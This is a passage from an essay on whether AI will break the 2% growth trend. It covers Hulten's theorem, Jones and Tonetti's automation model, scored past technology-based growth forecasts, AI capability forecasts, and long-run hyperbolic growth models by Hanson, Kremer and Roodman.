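growth of total productivity = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + …

where s is a sector's share of output and g is its productivity growth. (Hulten's own version uses each sector's sales divided by GDP, which matters when sectors buy a lot from each other.) A sector with 4% of output whose productivity rises by 20% a year adds 0.04 × 20, or 0.8 points, to annual growth. That is a lot for an economy growing at 2%, but far less than 20% a year might suggest.

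The formula is exact only for small changes, because the shares change too. As productivity in a sector rises, its prices fall. Whether its share of spending then shrinks or grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace other things with the sector's product. When computing gets cheaper, for example, its share shrinks if the elasticity is below 1, because people don't buy enough extra computing to make up for the lower price, and grows if the elasticity is above 1.

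Here is what happens to the sector's contribution if its productivity keeps rising by 20% a year while productivity elsewhere stands still:

| Elasticity of substitution | Points added at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite productivity in the sector would raise income by only about 8.5%.

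Computers seem to behave like the sector with the low elasticity. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that computers earned about 3.7% of income in American private business before the dot-com boom, 4.3% at its peak, and 3.0% in recent years. Businesses now spend a smaller share of their income on computers, even though they get vastly more computing power. Productivity in the industry that makes computers and electronics grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017. Multiplying that rate by the income shares gives a contribution to growth of about 0.55 percentage points a year at the peak and 0.4 more recently. These estimates are rough because the productivity figure covers companies that make computers, while the income shares cover companies that use them.

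Computers probably do show up in GDP, but their contribution is easy to miss because it built up over decades, never got much above half a percentage point, and arrived while the effects of older inventions were fading.

The same formula shows what Patel's objection requires. Labour earns about 65% of income in American private business. If machines could do all of that work and got better at it by 5% a year, they would add more than three percentage points to annual growth. Karpathy guesses that work someone could do from home on a computer makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy. Productivity growth of 20% a year in that part would still initially add two to four points, which would be hard to overlook. His forecast therefore holds only if AI improves this work more slowly than that, or if the work's share of income shrinks quickly.

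### Growth without new automation

Hulten's theorem can be used to measure what an invention contributed, but the double-counting claim also depends on what would have happened without it. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford try to estimate this for automation. In their model, production requires many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. A firm automates a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would.

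The model leads to a short equation,

TFP growth = b + s × m

where b is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from everything else unrelated to machines, s is the share of income that goes to capital, and m is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put b at no more than −0.1% a year and m at 3.6 points or more. Capital's share averaged 35%, so improving machines account for essentially all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP.

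They then imagine that firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, when machines did about a third of them. Machines would still have improved at the historical rate, but only at the tasks they already did. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth, with productivity rising by around 12% over those 73 years instead of about 140%. As in the table above, the cause is that machines confined to their 1950 tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost nothing, whereas in reality it reached 42%.

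The 87% figure is very uncertain. It drops to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper used 0.5 and so reported that "essentially all" TFP growth would have disappeared. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

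The bigger problem is that no dataset recorded which tasks machines were doing. Jones and Tonetti instead had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. They call this their "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and almost no case remains for automation as the main source of growth. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines and people would have improved at the same rates after 1950 whether or not automation continued, though they acknowledge that research effort would presumably have shifted.

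If the estimates are roughly right, they support the idea that growth needed a constant supply of automation. They also quantify the double-counting claim. Since 1950, machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, so AI that only keeps up this pace is already in the trend. AI would add to the trend if it raised the pace across the whole economy to the roughly 4% that ChatGPT estimated for computer making. Jones and Tonetti don't conclude that growth must stay constant, and growth speeds up slowly when they run their model into the future.

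### Running faster to grow at the same rate

Research effort has also had to rise a great deal. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth = research effort × research productivity.

Research productivity here means how much growth a given amount of research produces. If growth is constant while research effort increases, research productivity must be falling. Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling was 18 times larger in the 2010s than in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern in agriculture, in medicine and in data on individual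 firms.

This is a problem for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He is right that money flowed into computing as it became more useful. But if each generation of computers had, on balance, made the next one easier to design, keeping up the same pace should not have taken 18 times as much research. Better tools evidently did not make up for the problems getting harder.

Better research tools haven't sped up growth so far, which gives some support to extending the trend, because AI might also only offset the growing difficulty of research. But the expansion of research behind the 2% trend can't go on forever, as Fernald and Jones point out. If that expansion slows and nothing replaces it, extending the trend gives a forecast that is too high. AI could then do a lot of useful research and only bring growth back to 2%. To push growth above the trend, AI would have to increase research effort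 faster than the hiring of scientists and engineers did in the past, or slow the decline in research productivity.

### Does GDP miss the gains?

Computers may also have sped up growth without the increase showing up in the statistics. GDP measures what people pay for, so a free map or search engine adds little beyond the advertising that funds it. A phone that replaces a camera, a music player and an atlas can reduce measured spending while making its owner better off. Statisticians adjust prices for better quality, but they can't easily do so when a product is free or entirely new.

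For computers to have raised the growth rate, the gains missing from official figures would have to be very large. If true growth had been 3% a year over the last thirty years and the official figure was 2%, people would by now be receiving uncounted benefits worth about a third of measured income. Explaining just the slowdown that ITIF describes, from 2.3% to 1.6%, would require uncounted output of around 13% of the total by 2025, all of it new since 2007. Jones and Tonetti put the whole software industry at about 2% of GDP. Free services could be worth several times what software companies earn, but a gap this large would be hard to explain this way.

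Official figures also missed much of the benefit of earlier inventions. GDP doesn't include the value of the many lives antibiotics saved, and no price index fully captures the difference between a candle and an electric light. As with the quality improvements Kurzweil complained about, the gap between measured and actual benefits can hide an acceleration only if it has grown, and the existence of valuable free services isn't enough to show that it has.

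A technology forecast can also be right about people's lives but wrong about GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might give the average person several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to people than any change in economic growth. But very little of that benefit would appear directly in income per person, so someone forecasting GDP should leave it out.

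### What the record implies about the next invention

The inventions of the last 150 years probably sustained the trend, but that doesn't mean every future invention must fit it. The record contains only a handful of technologies on the scale of electricity or the computer, and their effects overlap too much for each to count as a separate test. The 2% growth rate is also a sum of contributions that can vary a lot while the total stays constant.

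How much we can infer from the record depends on why the sum stayed constant. One possible reason is averaging: if growth comes from thousands of mostly small, unrelated improvements, good and bad luck largely cancel out. Averaging would keep the trend reliable only while no single technology dominated growth, and a technology able to do most human work would dominate it.

The other reason is that whatever improves fastest tends to receive a falling share of income. This would limit the effect of even a very large invention, because the better it got, the less further improvement would matter. It is a stronger argument for expecting AI to fit the trend, and the figures for computers since 2000 support it. But it holds only if people continue to do the tasks that remain scarce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share of income falls when machines get better at tasks they already do and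 rises when they take over new ones. Computer prices fell faster than computers took over new tasks. If AI takes over new tasks faster than its price falls, its share of income could grow.

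## How have technology-based growth forecasts turned out?

Between 2000 and 2005, several people made growth forecasts for specific dates, based on the progress they expected in computing. Most of those dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with official statistics and with a simple forecast of 2% growth over the same years.

Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, gave the most precise numbers. Kurzweil had claimed that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, and Kling reasoned that productivity growth should then double every decade too. It would rise from 3.5% a year in the decade ending in 2005 to 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. By 2025, productivity would be more than seven times higher, and average income would have risen from $35,000 to over $250,000 in constant dollars. Kling was working out what Kurzweil's law implied, without quite endorsing it.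 He hoped it would come true, but he said he would write another essay about his doubts about artificial intelligence, and he still disliked the government's growing promises to future retirees.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* index, output per hour grew by 1.6% a year from 2005 to 2015. The bureau's nearly identical quarterly index, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, covers later years and puts growth over the next ten years at about 1.9% a year. Output per hour therefore rose by 41% in twenty years, and Kling's figure for 2025 was about five times the actual level. A forecast of 2% a year would have been 6% too high. The trustees of Social Security had assumed 1.6% a year, which Kling thought Kurzweil would find "ludicrously pessimistic", but that rate would have put the 2025 level only 2% too low.

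Part of Kling's error came from starting with growth during a productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s. Even with his 3.5% rate held constant for twenty years, his forecast would have been about 41% too high. (Growth in that decade was nearer 3.0% on current data.) The two doublings multiplied the overshoot by a further 3.7.

The 2% forecast was less accurate for income per person, which also depends on how many hours people work. Income per person rose by only 29% between 2005 and 2025, according to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, extended by a year with growth rates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita*. A trend forecast made in 2005 would have been about 16% too high. A forecast that added the same number of dollars as in the previous twenty years would have been 4% too high, as one would expect from Philippon's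 work.

### Bahner, Chambers and Kurzweil's own number

Mark Bahner, the reader who extended growth rates in a straight line, also made a forecast for world income per person. He relied on Kurzweil's knowledge of computers for it. In the 2004 discussion on Econlib, he promised to "readily admit" that his model was wrong if growth did not match his numbers. The figures in the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* are well below them:

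| Period | Bahner's forecast, per year | Actual growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 3% | 1.7% |
| 2010–2020 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 2020–2024 | 7% (for 2020–2030) | 3.0% |

The pandemic distorts the last two rows. Growth was 1.8% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 1.6% from 2019 to 2024, so it did not accelerate before or after the crisis. The World Bank series also converts currencies at market exchange rates, which gives less weight to fast-growing poor countries. Converting at purchasing power, which corrects for lower prices in poor countries, raises growth by far too little to close the gap. The Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* figures imply growth of 1.9% a year between 1990 and 2024 on that basis, compared with about 1.6% at market rates.

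Bahner's straight line through past growth rates, without any help from Kurzweil, would have overshot by around 30% by 2024.

John Chambers ran Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that the internet runs on. At the World Economic Forum in 2000, he predicted that information technology would let the American economy grow by 5% a year for the foreseeable future, according to *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion column in the Gulf Times. He also expected the internet to make up half of GDP by 2010. Income per person grew by 0.8% a year from 2000 to 2010 and by 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2024. Adding population growth of just under 1% gives total growth of roughly 2% a year. Growth exceeded 5% only in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Income per person fell by 2.6% in 2020 and rose by 5.8% in 2021, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

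Kurzweil rarely put numbers on economic growth. The FAI essay cites an exception in the January 2001 version of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he wrote that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that recessions would probably be shallow and short. He left the key paragraph out of later reprints. Between 2002 and 2024, total growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, and the recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the Depression.

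Here are the three dated forecasts, with the 2% forecast scored over the same years. For Chambers, the 2% forecast is 2% growth per person plus actual population growth.

| Forecast | Predicted multiple | Actual multiple | Forecast too high by | 2% forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling on Kurzweil: US output per hour, 2005–2025 | 7.3 | 1.41 | 418% | 6% |
| Bahner: world GDP per person, 2000–2024 | 2.9 | 1.51 | 90% | 7% |
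| Chambers: US total GDP, 2000–2024 | 3.2 | about 1.65 | about 95% | 17% |

The 2% forecast wins easily, but it was also too high every time.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil attributes the missing growth to free digital products that GDP doesn't count. In a passage that FAI quotes, he estimates that social media is worth over $1 trillion a year to American users, which was about 5% of GDP at the time. Even if GDP had included all of it, the forecasts in the table would still have been far too high.

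### When trend forecasts fail

Trend forecasts have had bad decades too, and the worst began in 1973. American income per person had grown by 3.0% a year since 1960, and a forecaster who extended that rate would have overestimated income in 2000 by 30%. World income per person had grown by 3.1% a year, and extending that rate to 2000 gives a figure 59% too high, which is not so far from Bahner's 90%.

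A longer historical trend would have given an accurate forecast for the United States. Extending 2% annual growth from 1973 gives an income for 2000 that is only 1.5% too low, because growth after 1973 was close to its average over the previous century. The slowdown looked like a break in the trend to anyone whose data began in 1960. Using a longer trend helped less for the world as a whole, where a 2% forecast from 1973 would still have been 19% too high by 2000.

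So "extrapolate the trend" is incomplete advice unless it includes which years to use. Kling's 3.5% and the 3% of 1973 were both recent averages taken at the end of an unusually good period. Forecasting a return to the long-run average, which was already known in 1973 and 2005, worked well in both cases. But growth has been below that average since about 2007, and forecasters have to decide whether this shortfall is another temporary deviation.

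In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) predicted that income per person would grow by 0.9% a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007, less than half its 2.0% average from 1891 to 2007. It has grown by 1.25% a year so far. Gordon's forecast looks more accurate than the long-run trend to date, since his rate gives a level for 2025 that is 6% too low, while 2% growth from the same starting point gives one that is 14% too high.

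But Gordon published in early 2014, when the financial crisis and the weak recovery were already in the data. From 2013 to 2025, income per person grew by 1.8% a year. If both forecasts start in 2013, the 2% forecast overestimates 2025 income by less than 3%, while Gordon's 0.9% forecast underestimates it by 10%. By 2025, income had already reached the level it would reach in 2032 if it grew at Gordon's rate from 2007. He could still be right about the whole period from 2007 to 2032, but growth would have to be very slow from here.

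### Kurzweil's predictions about technology

These growth forecasts could have been wrong about the inventions or about their effect on output. Kurzweil's record on inventions is easier to check than most because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, organised the best-known assessments of Ray Kurzweil's predictions. For the first, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the material for 2009 into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Only one volunteer rated all 172. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, did a separate assessment. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong gave volunteers 105 statements in random order and the same kind of scale (*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*). Thirty-four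 people replied. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown of their answers.

| Predictions for | Who judged | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil judged 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 correct, and 127 of 147 on another list. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

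These percentages are less reliable than they look. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. The volunteers rated this as two predictions, and one of them marked the first false and the second true. A forecaster can raise his score by including enough safe predictions like the second. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so one mistake about virtual reality or chip design can make several of them wrong. And there is no obvious baseline for comparison. Armstrong thought 30% was much better than chance, but conceded when readers pressed him that this was a subjective impression.

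The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. The volunteers who assessed the 2019 predictions gave especially poor ratings to those about virtual reality, such as a "fully convincing" environment for the sense of touch. Years later, a reader of the first assessment noticed that Kurzweil had generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done better on software. Real-time captioning and usable machine translation arrived only shortly before 2019.

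Kurzweil's forecasts seem to run late even for the price of computing, his best series. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a Substack essay, reports that on his forecast, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2023. By his own data, it bought about a hundredth of that. If the comparison is right, computing is about nine years behind his forecast, at the pace implied by the 11,200-fold improvement he gives since 2005.

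But a nine-year delay cannot explain the growth figures. Delaying Kling's version of the forecast by a decade would mean productivity growth of 3.5% in the decade to 2015 and 7% in the decade to 2025, but actual growth was 1.6% and 1.9%. Computing power per dollar rose by a factor of thousands while productivity growth fell, so most of the error must be in the step from technology to output.

### Forecasts of AI capability

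Forecasters of AI have more often made the opposite mistake in recent years and expected too little. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed the answers of all 421 participants. Five questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems:

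| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
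| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though nearly exact on two of those. Participants gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold. Their largest underestimate was of revenue, which was nearly twice the median forecast. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

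The revenue question used an outdated baseline from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated that revenue had already reached $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many participants expected it to double or triple, and tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but the companies' revenue grew almost fivefold.

The AI Digest recruited participants mostly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not a sceptical group. Those with longer timelines forecast the benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but the difference was too small to mean much. Participants could also overreact to news. Before OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, their median forecast for that test was well below the eventual result, and afterwards it was a little too high.

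The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, similarly found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, 2026).

A trend forecaster should take this record seriously, because it removes one easy objection to technology forecasts, that the technology itself always disappoints. It does little to show that growth will rise. Revenue is the closest thing in the survey to economic output, and the $30.4 billion that surprised everyone was around a tenth of a percent of American GDP. (Why capability and output can diverge so much is a separate problem.)

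### Simple methods and experts

Most of the forecasts discussed so far come from a few individuals, but other studies have used larger samples. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, checked past technology forecasts against events. Of the nine features they tested, only the method and the time horizon were associated with accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. But forecasts drawn from experts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Kurzweil's predictions that came true late fit that conclusion fairly well.

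The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised public competitions since 1982 in which rival methods predict the same data. In the first, covering 1,001 series, statistically sophisticated methods did no better on average than simple ones. The second tested the judgement of five forecasters, who were given 29 series, most of them from companies, and could ask the companies for any extra information. The extra information made little or no difference to their accuracy.

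These results favour simple extrapolation, but they cover only short periods. The second competition tested forecasts up to 15 months ahead, and even the yearly series in the others were forecast only about six years ahead. Over six years, the difference between 2% and 3% growth is about 6% of income, so almost any sensible method is accurate enough. Complex methods also did better in later competitions. The winner of the fourth, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, combined a standard smoothing formula with a neural network. None of the competitions could test whether a trend will continue after an invention with no precedent in the data.

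### Which forecasts people remember

Nobody has drawn a random sample of growth forecasts based on technology. Bahner's forecast survives because he wrote it under a blog post that people still read. Chambers's appears in a column whose author argues that AI won't raise growth either, next to another failed prediction, from the 1960s, when President Lyndon Johnson launched an inquiry into whether computers might "eliminate all but a few jobs". A writer making that case has no reason to look for technology forecasts that came out right. Academic work has a similar selection problem. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five famous cases in depth, including Kurzweil's book.

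The bias can run the other way. Kling opened his essay with a story from the economist Robert Fogel about his teacher Simon Kuznets, who helped invent national income accounting. Kuznets used to tell students that economists in 1850, and again at the end of the nineteenth century, had written that progress had been too fast to continue. He said that science fiction writers came closest to predicting what happened, but even they were too pessimistic. Kuznets had also chosen his examples, so they may not be representative.

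The three forecasts in the table above aren't independent either. Chambers, Bahner and Kling all wrote between 2000 and 2005, had computers and the internet in mind, and had just seen productivity growth speed up, so their failure is closer to one observation than to three. It is strong evidence against inferring growth rates from the price of computing, but much weaker evidence about machines that could replace researchers, which didn't exist in any of the three forecast periods.

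Scoring also leaves out forecasts whose dates are still in the future. The forecasts that can be scored are therefore mostly those that expected growth to take off early, and any that expected it by 2015 have already failed. It is too early to judge Kling's 2004 forecast that growth would reach 10% a year by the middle of the century, or one he quoted from the economist Robin Hanson, that the world could enter a new phase of growth within about seventy years, with wealth doubling every week or two.

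Such forecasts are far higher than ordinary ones. The same Econlib post compares an average projection from the economic literature of $22,900 for world GDP per person in 2100 with a figure of over $20 million attributed to Kling. If world growth since 2000 continued to the end of the century, GDP per person would reach about $36,000. That is much closer to the projection from the literature, but growth so far would look the same even if the economy were going to take off in the 2040s.

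## Has growth ever broken from its trend?

Growth has sped up permanently at least once, during the Industrial Revolution, and a forecaster who extended the trend of earlier centuries would have missed it. Economists disagree about whether this was a one-time break, the latest in a series of breaks, or the steepest part of an acceleration that began with farming. Each interpretation leads to a different forecast, and choosing between them means relying on estimates for centuries when hardly anyone measured output.

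### Growth rates before and after industrialisation

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person to get world output for the last million years. Much of the later debate uses his figures, which imply these growth rates:

| Period | Total GDP, per year | GDP per person, per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
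| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.0004% | almost zero | A few rough guesses at population |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.04% | 0.002% | Mostly archaeology |
| AD 1–1500 | 0.08% | 0.02% | Censuses and records for some regions |
| 1500–1750 | 0.3% | 0.1% | Censuses and records for some regions |
| 1750–1850 | 0.7% | 0.2% | Income estimates from 1820 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 0.95% | Income estimates |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 1.1% | Income estimates |
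| 1950–2000 | 4.0% | 2.1% | National statistics for most countries |

Before farming, total GDP took nearly 200,000 years to double. Under farming it took between 900 and 1,800 years, and in the late twentieth century about 18 years. Until 1800 most of this growth was in population. Better ways to grow wheat mainly led to more people, and incomes hardly changed.

The population figures come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), which took most of them from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The atlas bases its figures from 200 BC onwards on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and its earlier figures on archaeology and anthropology. McEvedy and Jones defended their method by saying, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." De Long found that rival estimates mostly agreed closely, but warned that this doesn't make them correct.

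The income figures before 1820 are weaker still, because De Long inferred them from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier centuries. The economic historian Angus Maddison instead assumed that income in Asia and Africa did not grow between 1500 and 1820, while western Europe's grew by 0.2% a year.

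De Long also published a second series, which he preferred, with a bonus for goods that did not exist in 1800. He estimated that such goods made up about three-quarters of modern spending, so he multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, a step he called "somewhat arbitrary". The table above does not include this bonus, but the figures Mark Bahner used on Econlib do. It adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800, which is why growth in Bahner's figures jumps at that date. Without the bonus, growth does not jump until after 1850.

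### A trend forecast made in 1750

Suppose that someone in 1750 had De Long's figures, which of course nobody did, and wanted to forecast world income per person. It had risen from $512 in 1500 to $662, in 1990 dollars, a gain of 29% in 250 years. Extending the same growth rate gives these forecasts:

| Year | Forecast | De Long's estimate | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | $697 | $722 | 3% |
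| 1850 | $734 | $788 | 7% |
| 1900 | $772 | $1,263 | 39% |
| 1950 | $813 | $2,138 | 62% |
| 2000 | $856 | $6,103 | 86% |

The error is even larger for total GDP. For 1750 to 2000, the same method gives growth by a factor of 2.2, but GDP actually grew by a factor of 80.

The forecast looks fine for the first hundred years. Its 7% error is well within the uncertainty of the data, so even in 1850 the world figures would have given little reason to abandon the old trend. The method had also worked tolerably well earlier: in AD 500 or AD 1000, extending the previous five centuries' growth over the next five would have given an error of less than 30%.

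A technology forecast from 1750 would not necessarily have done better. Steam engines existed, but they mostly pumped water out of mines, and a forecaster would have had to infer from them that incomes would rise ninefold.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a few long phases, each with its own constant growth rate. He fitted them to two million years of world output, using De Long's preferred series with newer population estimates for the time before farming. In the model he liked best, three phases are enough:

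| Phase | Output doubles every | Largest part of the economy from | Speed compared with the phase before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

(The phase before hunting is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.)

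World output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained the gap by saying that the economy was still in a slow transition, and that its industrial part would not outweigh the older part until 2020.

In Hanson's account, a new growth phase starts as a small sector that already grows at the new rate but has little effect on total output until it is large. Farming populations had been growing for several thousand years before they dominated world output. Hanson suggests science may have played the same role for industry, since the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took roughly a century to double.

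He estimated the speed of a next phase by assuming it would be faster than industry by one of the factors in the table. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Kling's quoted forecast of wealth doubling every week or two comes from this calculation.

The timing of the next phase is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the phases have in common. If each one multiplies world output by a similar amount, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, since hunting raised output by 8.9 doublings and farming by 7.6, while industry had already raised it by 9.2. Hanson then tried counting only the doublings of the hunting or farming sector while it was the largest, and got 2067 and 2075. In May 2000 he wrote that it was hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December he was more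 cautious, and in the abstract of the final version (Hanson 2000) he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

The weaker wording seems right, because Hanson had only two transitions between economic phases to work with, plus one from the evolution of brains. He did test his approach by refitting the models to data ending in 1900. A simpler model with four phases predicted that output would multiply by 35 over the twentieth century, and on his data it multiplied by 37. The three-phase model predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060. Hanson concluded that such models predict speed better than timing.

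Their record since then is worse. If industry had caught up with the older economy in 2020, world output would have been growing by about 5.5% a year by then. It grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, and would still be well below 5.5% with De Long's bonus for new goods added.

### The hyperbolic equation

The other reading has no separate phases. Growth speeds up continuously because a larger economy grows faster:

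growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here Y is total output or population, s is a constant, and B says how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and the equation has the solution

Y(t) = [Y(0)^(−B) − B·s·t]^(−1/B).

The expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, Y is infinite, and this happens after

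t* = 1 / (B × g₀)

years, where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. With B at 0.5 and growth at 1% a year, output becomes infinite after 200 years.

Adding up the doubling times shows why the date is finite. If B is 1, each doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. The whole series sums to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes 100 years and output stays finite at every date.

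Kremer gave this equation an economic explanation. In his simplest model, output depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × p^α, with α below 1.

Because land is limited, more people means less output per person. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows until income falls to subsistence level, so better technology supports more people at the same income. He also assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that an invention, once made, can be used by all. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and

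growth rate of A = g × p,

where g is research output per person. Since population keeps up with technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size:

growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] × p.

This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1. More people come up with more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people, so growth keeps speeding up.

In data going back a million years, Kremer found that population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. He also compared regions that had no technological contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and so presumably more people to start with, had faster technological change. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on estimates of ancient growth rates.

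A forecaster in 1750 would have predicted the population in 2000 better with Kremer's equation than with a constant growth rate, though how much better depends on the years used. Fitted to his population figures for 1700 and 1750, the equation predicts 7.3 billion people in 2000, when the actual figure was 6.3 billion, and an infinite number in 2027. Fitted to 1500 and 1750, it predicts only 2.4 billion in 2000 and an infinite number in 2110. Extrapolating the constant growth rate from each period gives 1.6 and 1.2 billion in 2000. The equation's curve is so steep near the infinite date that small errors in the early data produce enormous errors in the forecast.

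### Roodman's simulations

David Roodman (2020), in a study for Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Because an early invention or a plague affects everything that comes later, he used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics that lets random shocks feed into future growth. He fitted the equation to the data, letting B take any value, and then simulated thousands of alternative histories.

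Starting from 10,000 BC, half of the simulated economies reached infinite output by 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The chance that output would never become infinite was negligible in both cases. These probabilities assume that the model is right.

The model's growth rates were already too high when Roodman published. He also drew a smooth curve through the data on which world output becomes infinite in 2047, and his figures for it imply a B of about 0.56. The curve implies that output grew by 6.4% in 2019, but it actually grew by 3.7%. Using 3.7% and the same B in the formula for t* moves the date when output becomes infinite to about 2067.

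Roodman tested for breaks by fitting the model to the data up to a given date and checking where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surprises. The model was designed to produce accelerating growth but still underpredicted growth in the nineteenth century, and Roodman accepts that growth in that century probably broke with the past. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low.

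### What the early data can show

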